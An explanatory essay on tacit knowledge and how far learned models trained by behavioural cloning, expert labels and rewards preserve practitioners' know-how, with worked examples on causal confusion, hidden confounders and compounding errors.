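# Practical tacit knowledge captured by learned models: what is preserved and what practitioners lose

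## What is practical tacit knowledge, and what is a learned model?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in practice but cannot fully state. Nearly all skilled work, from nursing to running a furnace, involves some of it, and people mostly acquire it by working beside someone who already has it. The need for it is clearest when someone tries to do a job from written instructions alone. Around 1970, several laboratories tried to build a new carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser, from journal articles. Although the articles were good, everyone who relied on them alone built a device that looked like a laser but gave no beam. Harry Collins, a sociologist who followed these attempts, explained why in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Builders with only a circuit diagram naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode. The lead was too long, and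 its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) kept the laser from working. Builders who had spent time in a laboratory with a working laser made a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

Besides relying on apprenticeship, organisations that want to keep a skill can now train a computer model on records of skilled people at work until it reproduces their results. How much of the practitioners' know-how does such a model keep? Once the model does the work, do people retain enough skill to take over from it, correct it or rebuild it?

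### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell." Polanyi had already explained how this is possible in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). For example, a cyclist coordinates dozens of small muscular acts to stay upright, and she can ride well even if she has no idea how she does it, or the wrong idea.

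Polanyi explained this by distinguishing focal awareness, which a person has of whatever she attends to, from subsidiary awareness, which she has of the things she relies on while attending to it. A batsman watches the ball and relies on the bat; if he looks at the bat, he misses the stroke. The tacit part of a skill consists of details that the performer knows only by relying on them, and attending to them spoils the performance, at least for the moment.

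Recognition works the same way. British police in Polanyi's day built a suspect's likeness from a file of 550 facial features. The witness might pick out the man at a glance, but the likeness served only as one clue among others. Polanyi also drew on an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but named the wrong syllables when asked to identify them.

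Polanyi accepted that coaches teach skills and that motion studies break them into parts. But he answered that people could perform the movements before anyone had analysed them, and that instruction always leaves a gap which the pupil has to close by her own effort. So what is tacit today may become explicit later, at least in part.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn a related distinction in his 1945 lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That*. Knowing that something is so means grasping a fact, which a sentence can express, while knowing how to do something is an ability. Ryle was attacking the view that a skilled person first consults a rule and then obeys it. He argued that people can also choose and apply rules well or badly, so if every intelligent act needed a rule before it, nobody could ever begin. His distinction differs from Polanyi's, since some know-how is easy to describe. But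 it explains why externalisation, which turns tacit knowledge into words, rules or diagrams, is only partly successful, because someone who reads a manual learns facts but still has to acquire the ability.

### Metis and the work-to-rule strike

Polanyi's examples mostly concern one person's physical skill or perception, while the political scientist James C. Scott was interested in knowledge of particular places. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott argues that many large planned schemes, from collective farms to model cities, failed the people in them partly because planners ignored metis. He used this Greek word for the practical know-how that people gain by dealing with particular surroundings, machines and other people as these change.

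Scott's clearest example is the harbour pilot. A ship's captain who can navigate any ocean hands over control near a major port, because the pilot knows that port's currents, shifting sandbars, unmarked reefs and traffic. Much of this knowledge would be useless in the next harbour. Metis can sometimes be put into words. According to a New England legend, Native Americans told the settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were as big as a squirrel's ear. The rule is short, but it rests on long observation of local springs, and Scott suspected that a careful planter checked it against other signs.

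Scott also retold a story from medical training, one he had only heard, about a doctor who was unusually good at spotting early syphilis. Laboratory tests confirmed his diagnoses, but he could not say what he was noticing. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for several weeks until the three of them worked out that he was detecting a slight tremor of the eye. After that, any doctor could learn the sign. Whether or not the story is true, it describes one way tacit knowledge can become shared, and the colleagues needed a practising expert to watch.

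Scott argued more broadly that formal order in organisations is always to some degree "parasitic on informal processes" that the formal scheme does not recognise and cannot create or maintain by itself. Trade unions have long exploited this in the work-to-rule strike, in which employees slow work to a crawl by following every regulation and doing only what their job descriptions require. During a long dispute at Caterpillar, the heavy-equipment maker, workers went back to the procedures that the company's engineers had specified and dropped the quicker methods they had devised on the job, knowing that this would slow production and lower quality. Strikers want the slowdown and will choose the most obstructive reading of a rule, so a strike is a poor measure of how much the informal processes contribute. But it does show that the written procedures did not describe the work people had actually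 been doing. A model trained on the manual will therefore differ from one trained on a log of what workers did.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins studied tacit knowledge for four decades after the laser study and came to think that Polanyi's term covered several things. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divided tacit knowledge into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could tell but do not, for example because they are keeping it secret or do not realise that the other person needs it. Collins later remarked in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that much of what the laser builders lacked was of this sort. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals draw on it by living there. The rules of a language are the standard example. Riding a bicycle through traffic also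 takes some collective knowledge, because the rider has to know what other road users expect. For an example from a trade, Collins used the master baker, arguing that a machine can take over much of the baking but not the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable.

Real skills mix all of these, and to a learner they feel alike. An earlier paper by Collins, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), describes a case that shows how tangled they get. For some twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals have an extremely high quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million. Q is higher the more slowly a vibration dies away. Nobody outside Moscow had measured a value above about 50 million. A group at Glasgow measured one above 100 million in June 1999, but only after exchanging visits with the Russians.

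The method is to hang the crystal in a loop of thread, set it vibrating in a vacuum and time the decay. Some of what the Glasgow group learned was easy to state once somebody thought of it, such as using a very short thread and not wasting hours on a near-perfect vacuum during trial runs. The right amount of grease was harder to put into words. The Russians had stated in print that a fatty film on the thread, such as pork fat, was important, but they could not describe exactly how much to use. Their visiting physicist sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear to grease it. The Scots copied him and discovered that only some of them had suitable skin. They also learned how many days of poor readings to sit through before believing one. An Australian group reported its own replication that July, so visits were not the only way to succeed.

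The kind of tacit knowledge matters because a model learns only from what is recorded. Relational knowledge can be recorded as soon as someone thinks to measure the right thing, though asking may be easier. Somatic knowledge leaves traces that instruments can pick up, such as the path of a hand or the force of a grip, and a model can fit those traces without anyone putting the skill into words. Collective knowledge changes as the community changes, so a record holds the community's judgements only up to the day the recording stopped. Collins thought that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can at present foresee how to do so for collective knowledge. His claim is about explaining the knowledge, and whether machines can copy the behaviour is a separate dispute. Language complicates any simple ranking of the three kinds because it is Collins's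 own example of collective knowledge, yet large language models write fluent, idiomatic prose after training on enough text.

### What a learned model is

A programmer writes the steps of an ordinary computer program. A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples.

A very small model makes the procedure easy to follow. Suppose an experienced operator at a grain store turns up the dryer's burner when the grain comes in wetter. The model predicts her setting by multiplying the moisture reading by a single weight, w. On one day in the log the moisture was 20 and she chose a setting of 60. Training begins with an arbitrary weight, say 2, so the model predicts 40, which is 20 too low. The training program then changes the weight by a rule that shrinks the squared error:

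new w = old w + rate × error × moisture

With a rate of 0.001 the weight rises by 0.001 × 20 × 20, or 0.4, to 2.4, and the prediction moves to 48. The next pass brings it to 52.8. After enough passes the weight settles at 3 and the prediction at 60, without the operator stating a rule or a programmer writing one.

Large models use the same principle with far more numbers, from thousands to hundreds of billions or more. Most are neural networks, in which layers of simple units each add up weighted inputs, apply a fixed nonlinear function to the total and pass the result to the next layer. The training program calculates small changes to all the weights at once that would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats this over many examples. When the examples pair situations with an expert's actions, engineers call the method behavioural cloning.

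A person can read the weight in the grain dryer model as three points of burner for each point of moisture. In a large network, each weight affects the response to many different inputs and each response depends on many weights, so there is usually no single number that stands for "the grain smells musty, go easy". The arrangement of the weights is also partly arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, together with all their connections, reorders the weights without changing the model's behaviour. Two training runs from different random starting points can also produce models that behave almost alike but have quite different weights. An engineer can therefore print out every number and still have nothing that a new operator could follow. Researchers can recover part of what a network has learned, but this takes investigation beyond reading the weights.

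If people cannot say how they do a task, a programmer has no steps to write down. Computers therefore took over bookkeeping long before they could reliably tell a cat from a dog. The economist David Autor named this difficulty Polanyi's paradox in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), and it is why learning from examples matters so much for tacit knowledge. Autor described two ways around it. One is to simplify the surroundings until explicit rules are enough, as engineers do on an assembly line. Scott described the same strategy, and its risks, in Andean potato growing. Plant breeders designed a variety first and then expected farmers to make their fields uniform enough to suit it, and the new potatoes usually failed within three or four years. The other way is to supply examples instead of rules and let training find a pattern that fits them. Autor doubted in 2014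 how far this would reach, but it has since extended to face recognition, speech and writing working software.

Learning from data can also obscure knowledge that was already explicit. A column in Communications of the ACM uses the term "Polanyi's revenge" for the habit of learning from data even where people already have good explicit knowledge. It reports, from anecdotal evidence, that companies turn their written operating procedures into training data so that a model can relearn them. Procedures that any employee could read are then encoded in unreadable model weights.

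### Four things that can survive

Someone who says that a model has "preserved" a skill may mean any of four things.

1. The performance survives: a person or a machine still produces the same results under familiar conditions.
2. The knowledge survives: a person, a document or a model still holds what it takes to get unfamiliar cases right, where a practitioner would have done so.
3. People can read it: a competent newcomer can find the know-how in words, rules or diagrams, check it and dispute it.
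4. People can still do it: somebody can do the work now, without the model.

Collins held that machines don't know anything because they take no part in human social life, so he would object to mentioning a model in the definition of surviving knowledge. The definition requires only that the model get the unfamiliar cases right, which is weaker than requiring it to know anything.

These do not always occur together in practice. The *Communications of the ACM* column mentions a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma that was easily misled by surgical pen marks beside harmless moles. The system may have worked well on unmarked skin, but it had not learned that ink is not a sign of melanoma, which every dermatologist knows. The doctor in Scott's story had real knowledge that nobody, himself included, could put into words. The laser articles were readable, but people who had only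 the articles could not build the laser.

Charts and compasses preserve both performance and readable knowledge, but a human ability still fades when sailors rely on them. Bugis sea captains in Indonesia could wake from a sound sleep below deck when a change in the waves altered the ship's roll. "These days, with charts and compasses, anyone can steer," the older seamen told an anthropologist whom Scott cites. Scott did not think every such loss was bad. Navigation had opened up to people who had never served a long apprenticeship, and hardly anyone who has matches wants to go back to flint and tinder.

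## How do models pick up know-how that experts cannot state?

Models pick up tacit know-how from records that pair a situation with what a skilled person did about it. For example, a Bugis captain might not have been able to say what woke him, but an instrument could have logged the ship's roll and the course he then ordered. Such records come from logs of ordinary work, physical demonstrations, experts' labels on individual cases, and people's corrections and ratings of a model's output. Language models also pick up know-how from text that people wrote for other purposes, though this text, like the other records, leaves something out.

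### Logs of actions

An early attempt, *Learning to Fly* (Sammut et al., 1992), used a flight simulator modified to log what a person did while flying. A program then produced an autopilot from the log. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the procedure. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, taking off, turning twice and landing. Whenever a pilot moved the stick or changed the thrust or flaps, the simulator stored the action along with readings such as airspeed, altitude and the angle of the wings. The flights produced about 90,000 such events. A learning program then built decision trees, which are chains of simple tests, for each control. The rule learned from one pilot's take-offs was to pull back hard once the plane was moving, until the nose was more than 4 degrees up. Because the autopilot also copied the pilot's reaction delay, the nose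 usually ended up at 11 degrees, close to what the pilot achieved.

The log recorded what the pilot could have seen and what the pilot did, but not which reading prompted each action, or when. People take at least a second to respond to a sudden event, and pilots usually prepare a response in advance, so the researchers could only pair each action with the readings from shortly before it. The log also contained no goals, so they supplied the goals by hand, dividing the flight into seven stages and writing the code that switched from one to the next.

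Even so, the clones flew very smoothly. Human logs are full of slips and corrections after lapses of attention, and the learning program pruned these away. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, found the same "clean-up" effect in a simulated F-16, where the clone kept tighter control than the human it had learned from.

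These early clones consisted of rules, which some researchers wanted to read for insight into the operator's skill. The rules were often too long and tangled for that. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, looked for forms of clone that would provide this insight and also work as controllers. Most current clones are neural networks, which have no rules to read.

### The behavioural cloning objective

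The log becomes a list of M pairs, each with a situation s and the action a that the expert took in it. Write π(a | s, θ) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives to action a in situation s. As Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets it out, training looks for the weights

θ* = arg max over θ of Σ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ), summed over i = 1 to M

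Training adjusts the weights to make the expert's recorded actions as likely as possible, given the recorded situations. Suppose an operator opened a valve and the model gave that action a probability of 0.2. The pair contributes ln 0.2, or −1.61, to the sum of log probabilities. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the pair contributes −0.11. The logarithm is convenient because it turns a long product of probabilities into a sum. When the action is a quantity, like the burner setting on the grain dryer, training usually minimises the squared error instead.

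The formula has no term for the expert's reasons or for whether the action worked, and it treats every recorded action as correct. What the model learns also depends on what s contains. If the operator turned the burner down because the grain smelled musty, but nothing measured smell, training can only link her action to some other reading or treat it as noise.

### Physical demonstrations

A model can learn a manual skill from recordings of a person steering a robot through the task. *LocoPilot* (2026) fine-tuned a model on 258 such demonstrations. The model received two camera streams, the robot's readings of its own position and a written instruction, and it issued the same kind of command that the operator had sent. It could pick up a cube and place it on a target, but only in the simplest arrangements, when both were in view and the robot didn't have to make complicated turns.

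Touch is the main gap in demonstrations. *Ego2Real* (2026) notes that people controlling a robot remotely lack good touch feedback, so whatever they would normally do by feel never enters the demonstration. When people are filmed using their own hands, they can feel the object, but the camera doesn't record what they feel. According to *TouchSight* (2026), video captures where a hand is and how it moves, but not the moment of contact, the force of the grip or the spread of pressure across the palm. A film of the Russian physicist greasing his thread would show the thread crossing his nose, but little about how much grease it picked up.

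Models can recover some of the missing information about touch. *Ego2Contact* (2026) trains a model on video of people wearing pressure-sensing gloves to estimate touch from video alone. In simulation, robots with estimated touch did better than robots with no touch information, but gained only part of the benefit of real touch sensors.

### Corrections, ratings and rewards

Demonstrations mostly cover the situations that experts get into, so a learner that makes its own mistakes soon reaches situations they don't cover. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the learner acts, and the expert then supplies the action it should have taken in each situation. The learner then retrains on the original demonstrations and these corrections. The new data show how to recover from mistakes, but they still contain only the expert's actions, without the reasons for them.

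A rating holds even less information, because it records which of two answers a person preferred but not what would have improved the other. Reinforcement learning can use ratings as a reward, or score. The model generates actions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training aims to maximise the expected total reward, J = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], over the T steps of a task. This formula does not include the expert's actions, so the model may find a skill that no practitioner had.

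Many current systems combine imitation with practice. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, started a robot on human demonstrations, then let it practise while people marked each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes took over to correct it. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled how much the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. The group holds that imitation alone can at best match its demonstrations. The flight clones are a partial exception because they flew more steadily than their pilots, but they only refined a method the pilots already had. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) relies on people still less. Its 96 robots may start from expert data, but they then learn from the outcomes of their pooled attempts, without further demonstrations or corrections.

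AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, is the clearest case of a model whose skill came from no practitioner. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that guided its plans but were absent from human play. In one sequence of moves they found, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop to gain a lasting advantage in position, against the usual principle of not trading a more valuable piece for less valuable ones.

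They then turned the patterns into puzzles for four grandmasters. Each player tried a first set, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same ideas. The four players' scores rose from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42% and 38 to 44%. With only four players, a few dozen puzzles each and no comparison group, some of the rise may be because the later puzzles were easier. Still, the grandmasters' comments suggest they understood and valued at least some of the ideas, so know-how can also pass from a model to people.

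Rewards can also miss mistakes, because they usually measure only the result and not how the model reached it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL to Achieves State-of-the-Art on Text-to-SQL*, trained models to turn plain questions into database queries. The standard reward is 1 if the query returns the same result as a reference query. In a pilot run, 32.8% of these rewards went to queries not fully equivalent to the correct one. One query averaged the prices of individual items instead of whole orders, and passed because every order in the test database contained a single item.

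### Text in which practice has left traces

A language model first learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, and in doing so it can pick up regularities that nobody wrote down as rules. For example, if mechanics on a forum keep suggesting the cheap check before the expensive one, the model can learn that order even if no post states it.

The text that models learn from leaves out whatever practitioners only say aloud. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, a 2026 paper on tacit knowledge and machines, reports an argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists learn which papers to take seriously from talk within small, closed groups, which language models currently cannot reach. Transcripts of that talk would weaken the argument, which is partly about access. But even plentiful text may not be enough. Database queries are common online, yet Zhu and colleagues found that general models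 still trailed human professionals, because real questions are ambiguous and depend on the particular database.

### The Bridgewater experiment

Models can learn more directly from experts' labels. An expert gives a verdict on each case, and the record holds the case and the verdict but not the reasoning. In June 2026 the hedge fund Bridgewater and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, published a test of how much such labels add to written instructions. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six tasks from investors' daily reading. Three were judgements of relevance: whether an article matters to a senior investment professional, whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates, and whether a research document helps to answer a given question. The other three involved separating boilerplate from original content in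 research documents and emails.

Investors find tasks such as judging an article's relevance trivial but struggle to explain their decisions. They labeled an article about President Trump's insistence that Greenland was his irrelevant and one about US stocks falling after he threatened new tariffs on China relevant, though both mix geopolitics and finance.

Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. Experts then wrote fuller instructions and reframed some tasks. For news articles, they replaced two labels with three: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. For example, a small company's stock market debut is financial news but of little interest to an investor who follows whole economies. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s in percentage terms, and automatic searches for better prompts did not raise it further.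 The investors wanted at least 80% to trust a system in daily work.

The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, a model with freely available weights. It first bought labels from vendors whose staff were not experts, but models trained on these did poorly because many of the labels were wrong. Having investors relabel everything would have been expensive, so the team trained a model on the vendors' labels and tested it on the same documents. Where the model's answer still differed from the label, the case was either difficult or mislabelled, and the team sent only these cases to investors. This method saves experts' time, but it can miss a mistake that the labellers made consistently, because the model would learn to repeat it.

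The model learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward for its answers, rather than through behavioural cloning. A standard training method was not enough, so the final one rotated through the tasks in separate batches, changed the formula for updating the weights and kept the model close to its own best earlier version.

| Model and method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frontier models, plain task description | about 50% |
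| Frontier models, expert-written prompts | mid-70s |
| Best frontier model tested | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, standard recipe | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, final recipe | 84.7% |

### What the gap between 78.2% and 84.7% means

The trained model made about 15 errors per hundred documents, against 22 for the best prompted one. That fits the claim that labels capture judgement that instructions miss, and Bridgewater's version of the article credits "investor-taste labels" over public financial text. Yet the prompted models' largest improvement, about 25 points, came from written instructions. Much of what the plain prompts lacked was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which the investors could state once they had a reason to.

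The labels alone do not explain the remaining 6.5 points either. The comparison is between different models as well as different methods. When the team left out the rotation between tasks, accuracy fell to 72.2%, below the best prompted model. Half the tasks were about boilerplate, and on those the model may have learned house conventions more than investment judgement.

The test also measures only agreement with investors' labels. A model could agree without sharing the investors' reasons, by relying on some clue that happens to go with the right answer, as the melanoma system did with pen marks. The article doesn't report how often two investors agree, so it is hard to tell how close 84.7% is to the highest score a model could reach. The results come from the companies' own evaluation, and Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the service the team used for training. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude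 failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that both companies have an interest in the outcome.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study that supports the claim about labels more strongly. It compared written criteria with direct training on 42 tasks, such as predicting which papers win prizes or which stories readers vote for. Language models proposed the criteria and scored texts against them. A second model learned from the texts and people's verdicts as well. For votes on short stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and further criteria were expected to add almost nothing. The second model scored 0.79, or about 0.73 after corrections for irrelevant clues.

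The written criteria missed up to 28% of the predictable preference in coding, and 34–39% in creative writing and peer review. The gap tended to be wider where more people took part in the judgement, which fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. Surprisingly, the criteria captured about 85% of what was predictable in readers' votes on jokes. Spangher and colleagues suspect that language models have already learned enough about people from their training text to apply a criterion such as "shareable".

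They decline to call the gap tacit knowledge, because they have only ruled out other explanations, such as too few criteria or weak judges. Language models also wrote the criteria, so human experts might have stated more. When two people examined texts with large gaps, they often found clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could spot and name these qualities but often struggled to describe them further.

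## Does copying what experts do preserve what they know?

A model can agree with an expert on nearly every recorded case and still get unfamiliar cases wrong, in which case it has preserved the expert's performance but not the knowledge behind it. Copying can preserve both under conditions that researchers can state exactly, but records of real work often fail to meet them.

### When a copy performs as well as the expert

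The basic result concerns a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a clone earns the same average reward as the expert if it receives every reading that the expert's choice depended on and there is no unobserved confounder. An unobserved confounder is something missing from the record that influenced both the expert's action and how things turned out. Under these conditions, the average reward of a policy π is

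E_π[R] = Σ E[R | h] × P(h) × ∏ π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / P(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The sum runs over every possible history h of situations and actions, the product runs over the steps of the task, and P stands for frequencies in the expert's record. A perfect clone takes each action as often as the expert did in the same situation, so every fraction equals 1 and the formula gives the expert's average reward. Nobody has to know the reward, so an operator doesn't have to explain her goal. The model only needs enough demonstrations to estimate the frequencies.

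Bareinboim and colleagues use drone footage of motorway traffic to show how copying an expert can fail. A driver watches the tail light of the car ahead, which the footage doesn't show, and speeds up only if that car isn't slowing. If the car ahead slows half the time, a model trained to copy the driver from this footage learns only to speed up at random half the time. It speeds up as often as the driver, who always makes the right choice, but it is right just half the time.

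### The operator who listens to the pump

The failure is harder to notice when the log records something that usually accompanies the missing cause. Suppose an operator opens a valve whenever a pump knocks, which happens in 10% of hours, but the log records only the pump's temperature. The pump is hot in 90% of the hours when it knocks and in 5% of the others.

In 1,000 hours, the pump knocks in 100, and it is hot in 90 of those. It is also hot in 45 of the 900 quiet hours. The operator opens the valve when the pump knocks. A model that opens it whenever the pump is hot agrees with her in 90 of the knocking hours and 855 of the quiet ones, or 94.5% of the time. A manager who saw that figure might well conclude that the model had learned the operator's job.

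Now suppose that engineers fit a better cooling system, so knocking no longer heats the pump. The pump is hot in 5% of hours, whether or not it is knocking. The model matches the operator's choices in 5 knocking hours and 855 quiet ones. Agreement is still 86%, but the model misses 95 of the 100 knocking hours. Keeping the valve shut all the time would match her choices more often, in 90% of hours.

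A longer log would not have helped. Before the change, the operator opened the valve in 90 of every 135 hot hours, so cloning learns a probability of two-thirds, and more data only makes that estimate more precise. Retraining after the change would not help either. Heat would no longer predict when the operator opens the valve, so the model would learn to keep it shut. Its agreement with the operator would rise from 86% to 90%, but it would miss every knock. To do better, the model needs a microphone signal or some other reading that reflects the knocking.

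Medical records pose a similar problem. In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami (2026) point out that clinicians act on how ill a patient really is, while the record holds vital signs and laboratory values that also depend on how staff calibrate devices and fill in charts. If these practices differ between the hospital that supplied the data and the one that uses the model, cloning can have a bias that more data does not remove, and leaving out the unreliable measurements may not remove it either.

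Sometimes the log also contains influences that a model should not copy. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of airline ticket prices. Staff set the profit margin based on seasonal demand and outside events, which are missing from the data. Operating costs that the staff don't know about then push the final price up or down. A clone should try to infer the demand but treat the effect of the costs as noise.

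The method assumes that such noise fades after a known number of steps. Older parts of the history are then unrelated to the current noise, so training can use them to separate the expert's intention from the noise. In simulations, it outperformed earlier methods. It is still designed to estimate only the expert's average action given the history, because the history cannot fully replace what she knew.

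### Causes and their companions

Even when the record includes the true cause of an expert's action, a model trained to copy the expert may rely on something that merely accompanies that cause. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this problem causal confusion in 2019. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) adapts an example from the 2019 paper. A self-driving car learns from video filmed inside the cab, where a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking perfectly, so the model may learn to brake when it is on. But braking turns the light on, so a car that brakes only when the light is on may never brake.

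Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this with 15 Atari games. They recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing and trained clones on two versions of the video, one unaltered and one that also displayed the player's previous action on the screen. Players often repeat an action for several frames, so a clone can predict most of the recorded actions by repeating the last one. The clones scored lower in all 15 games when the previous action was displayed, even though that version contained everything in the unaltered one. In Qbert, the average score fell from 8,646 to 3,597.

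If an extra reading can do harm, engineers need a way to choose which readings a model should use. Zhang, Kumor and colleagues developed a criterion for this in 2020 and 2021, and Bareinboim and colleagues set it out in full. The criterion starts from a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. A back-door path is a chain of arrows between an action and the outcome, in which the first arrow points into the action. In the pump example, knocking makes the operator open the valve and also damages the pump, so the path runs from the valve back to the knocking and on to the damage.

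For every action, the criterion requires either that the chosen readings block all back-door paths or that the action makes no difference to the outcome once the later actions follow the cloned policy. The second condition covers mistakes that a later action makes harmless. If some choice of readings passes, a clone that uses them matches the expert in every environment that fits the diagram. If no choice from everything recorded before each action passes, any clone will fall short in at least one such environment. The pump's temperature fails the test because it is a side effect of the knocking and doesn't block the path, but a recording of the knock would pass.

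In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) tested the criterion on simulated robots in mazes. An ant-like robot with eight joints walks through a hidden wind. The expert, a trained program, has access to the robot's heading, while the imitator instead gets a compass that the wind disturbs. In the demonstrations, the compass readings correlate with the expert's turns, so a clone learns to turn by the compass. The researchers then changed the wind. They also built a similar task for a 21-joint humanoid, with hidden earth tremors and a vibration sensor.

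They compared four ordinary imitation methods with causal versions of the same methods, which use only the readings the criterion allows. In these tasks, that mainly meant leaving out the compass or the vibration sensor. Two of the methods, SQIL and IQ-Learn, also let the model practise in the simulator and train it to favour behaviour like the expert's. The table gives the share of attempts in which the robot reached its goal.

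| Task | Expert | Plain cloning | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6% | 0% | 77.9% | 90.7% | 84.3% |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 45.0% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% | 19.1% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The ordinary methods failed even with practice. In the ant mazes, SQIL and IQ-Learn also scored 0% when they used the compass. The last row is weak evidence because even the expert nearly always failed and the differences are within the margin of error.

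While the wind still followed its old pattern, the ordinary and causal versions of the practising methods earned about the same reward, so an engineer who tested them under familiar conditions would have had no warning. The causal versions had a large advantage, however, because the researchers had built the environments and knew the causal diagram. A plant engineer has no such diagram, but an experienced operator may know part of it, for example that one gauge reads high whenever the sun is on it. Asking her can therefore be more useful than recording another thousand hours of her work.

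### Small errors over a long task

A clone with all the right readings can still fail by drifting. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in situations like those in the demonstrations. A mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. Over a task of T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

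ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

The upper limit on the number of wrong steps grows with the square of the task's length. With one mistake per thousand steps, the limit is about 5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and about 500 in a task of 1,000. Ross and Bagnell published a bound of this kind in 2010, and for years it was the standard argument against plain behavioral cloning.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the best-known remedy, DAgger, in 2011. The expert corrects the learner during practice, so the learner trains on situations that its own mistakes lead to, and its error rate on the training data reflects how it will do alone. The method's bound on the total loss grows roughly with u × T × ε, where T is the number of steps, ε is that error rate, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can correct most mistakes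 within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. The advantage disappears if one mistake can ruin the whole batch, because u can then be as large as T.

Later theory was more favourable to plain cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra analysed cloning with the log-probability objective, which makes the expert's recorded actions as likely as possible. They counted how often a whole demonstration would go differently under the clone, instead of adding up mistakes step by step. If the same rule applies at every step, a long demonstration tests it many times, so a wrong rule is likely to be exposed. The number of demonstrations needed then does not have to grow with the length of the task, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the set of possible policies is not too complex. The theory also assumes that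 the model can represent the expert's policy. The pump operator's policy depends on a sound, so a model that receives only temperature cannot represent it.

In practice, long tasks remain difficult. In the tests by Tagor and colleagues, causal cloning reached 89% of the expert's success rate in the medium ant maze, where a successful run takes about 300 steps. It reached 71% in the large ant maze, which takes about 700 steps, and 31% with the humanoid in the medium maze, which takes more than 1,000. The humanoid is also harder to control, so length does not explain the whole decline. But in the large ant maze, the robot could be seen following the expert's route at first and then leaving it permanently.

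According to earlier work that Shao and colleagues cite, expert correction can also help with hidden causes, but they note that in many fields no expert is available to provide it. Correction works best when the model can infer the missing information from what has happened so far. If the pump's log contains no sign of the knocking, the operator could correct the model every day and it would still not learn when to open the valve.

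### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Even without hidden causes or drift, a model can predict its data almost perfectly and still not have learned the rule that produced them. Johannes Kepler, for example, could predict the planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses, but explaining the ellipses and answering questions about other kinds of motion required Isaac Newton's laws.

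Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network would learn Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in systems outside its training data.

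Under Newton's laws, a planet's motion depends on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers then created 100 small datasets, each with a different simple function of the state to predict, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. A model that organised its predictions by state should give similar answers for similar states. This one often gave different answers for nearly identical states and similar answers for very different ones.

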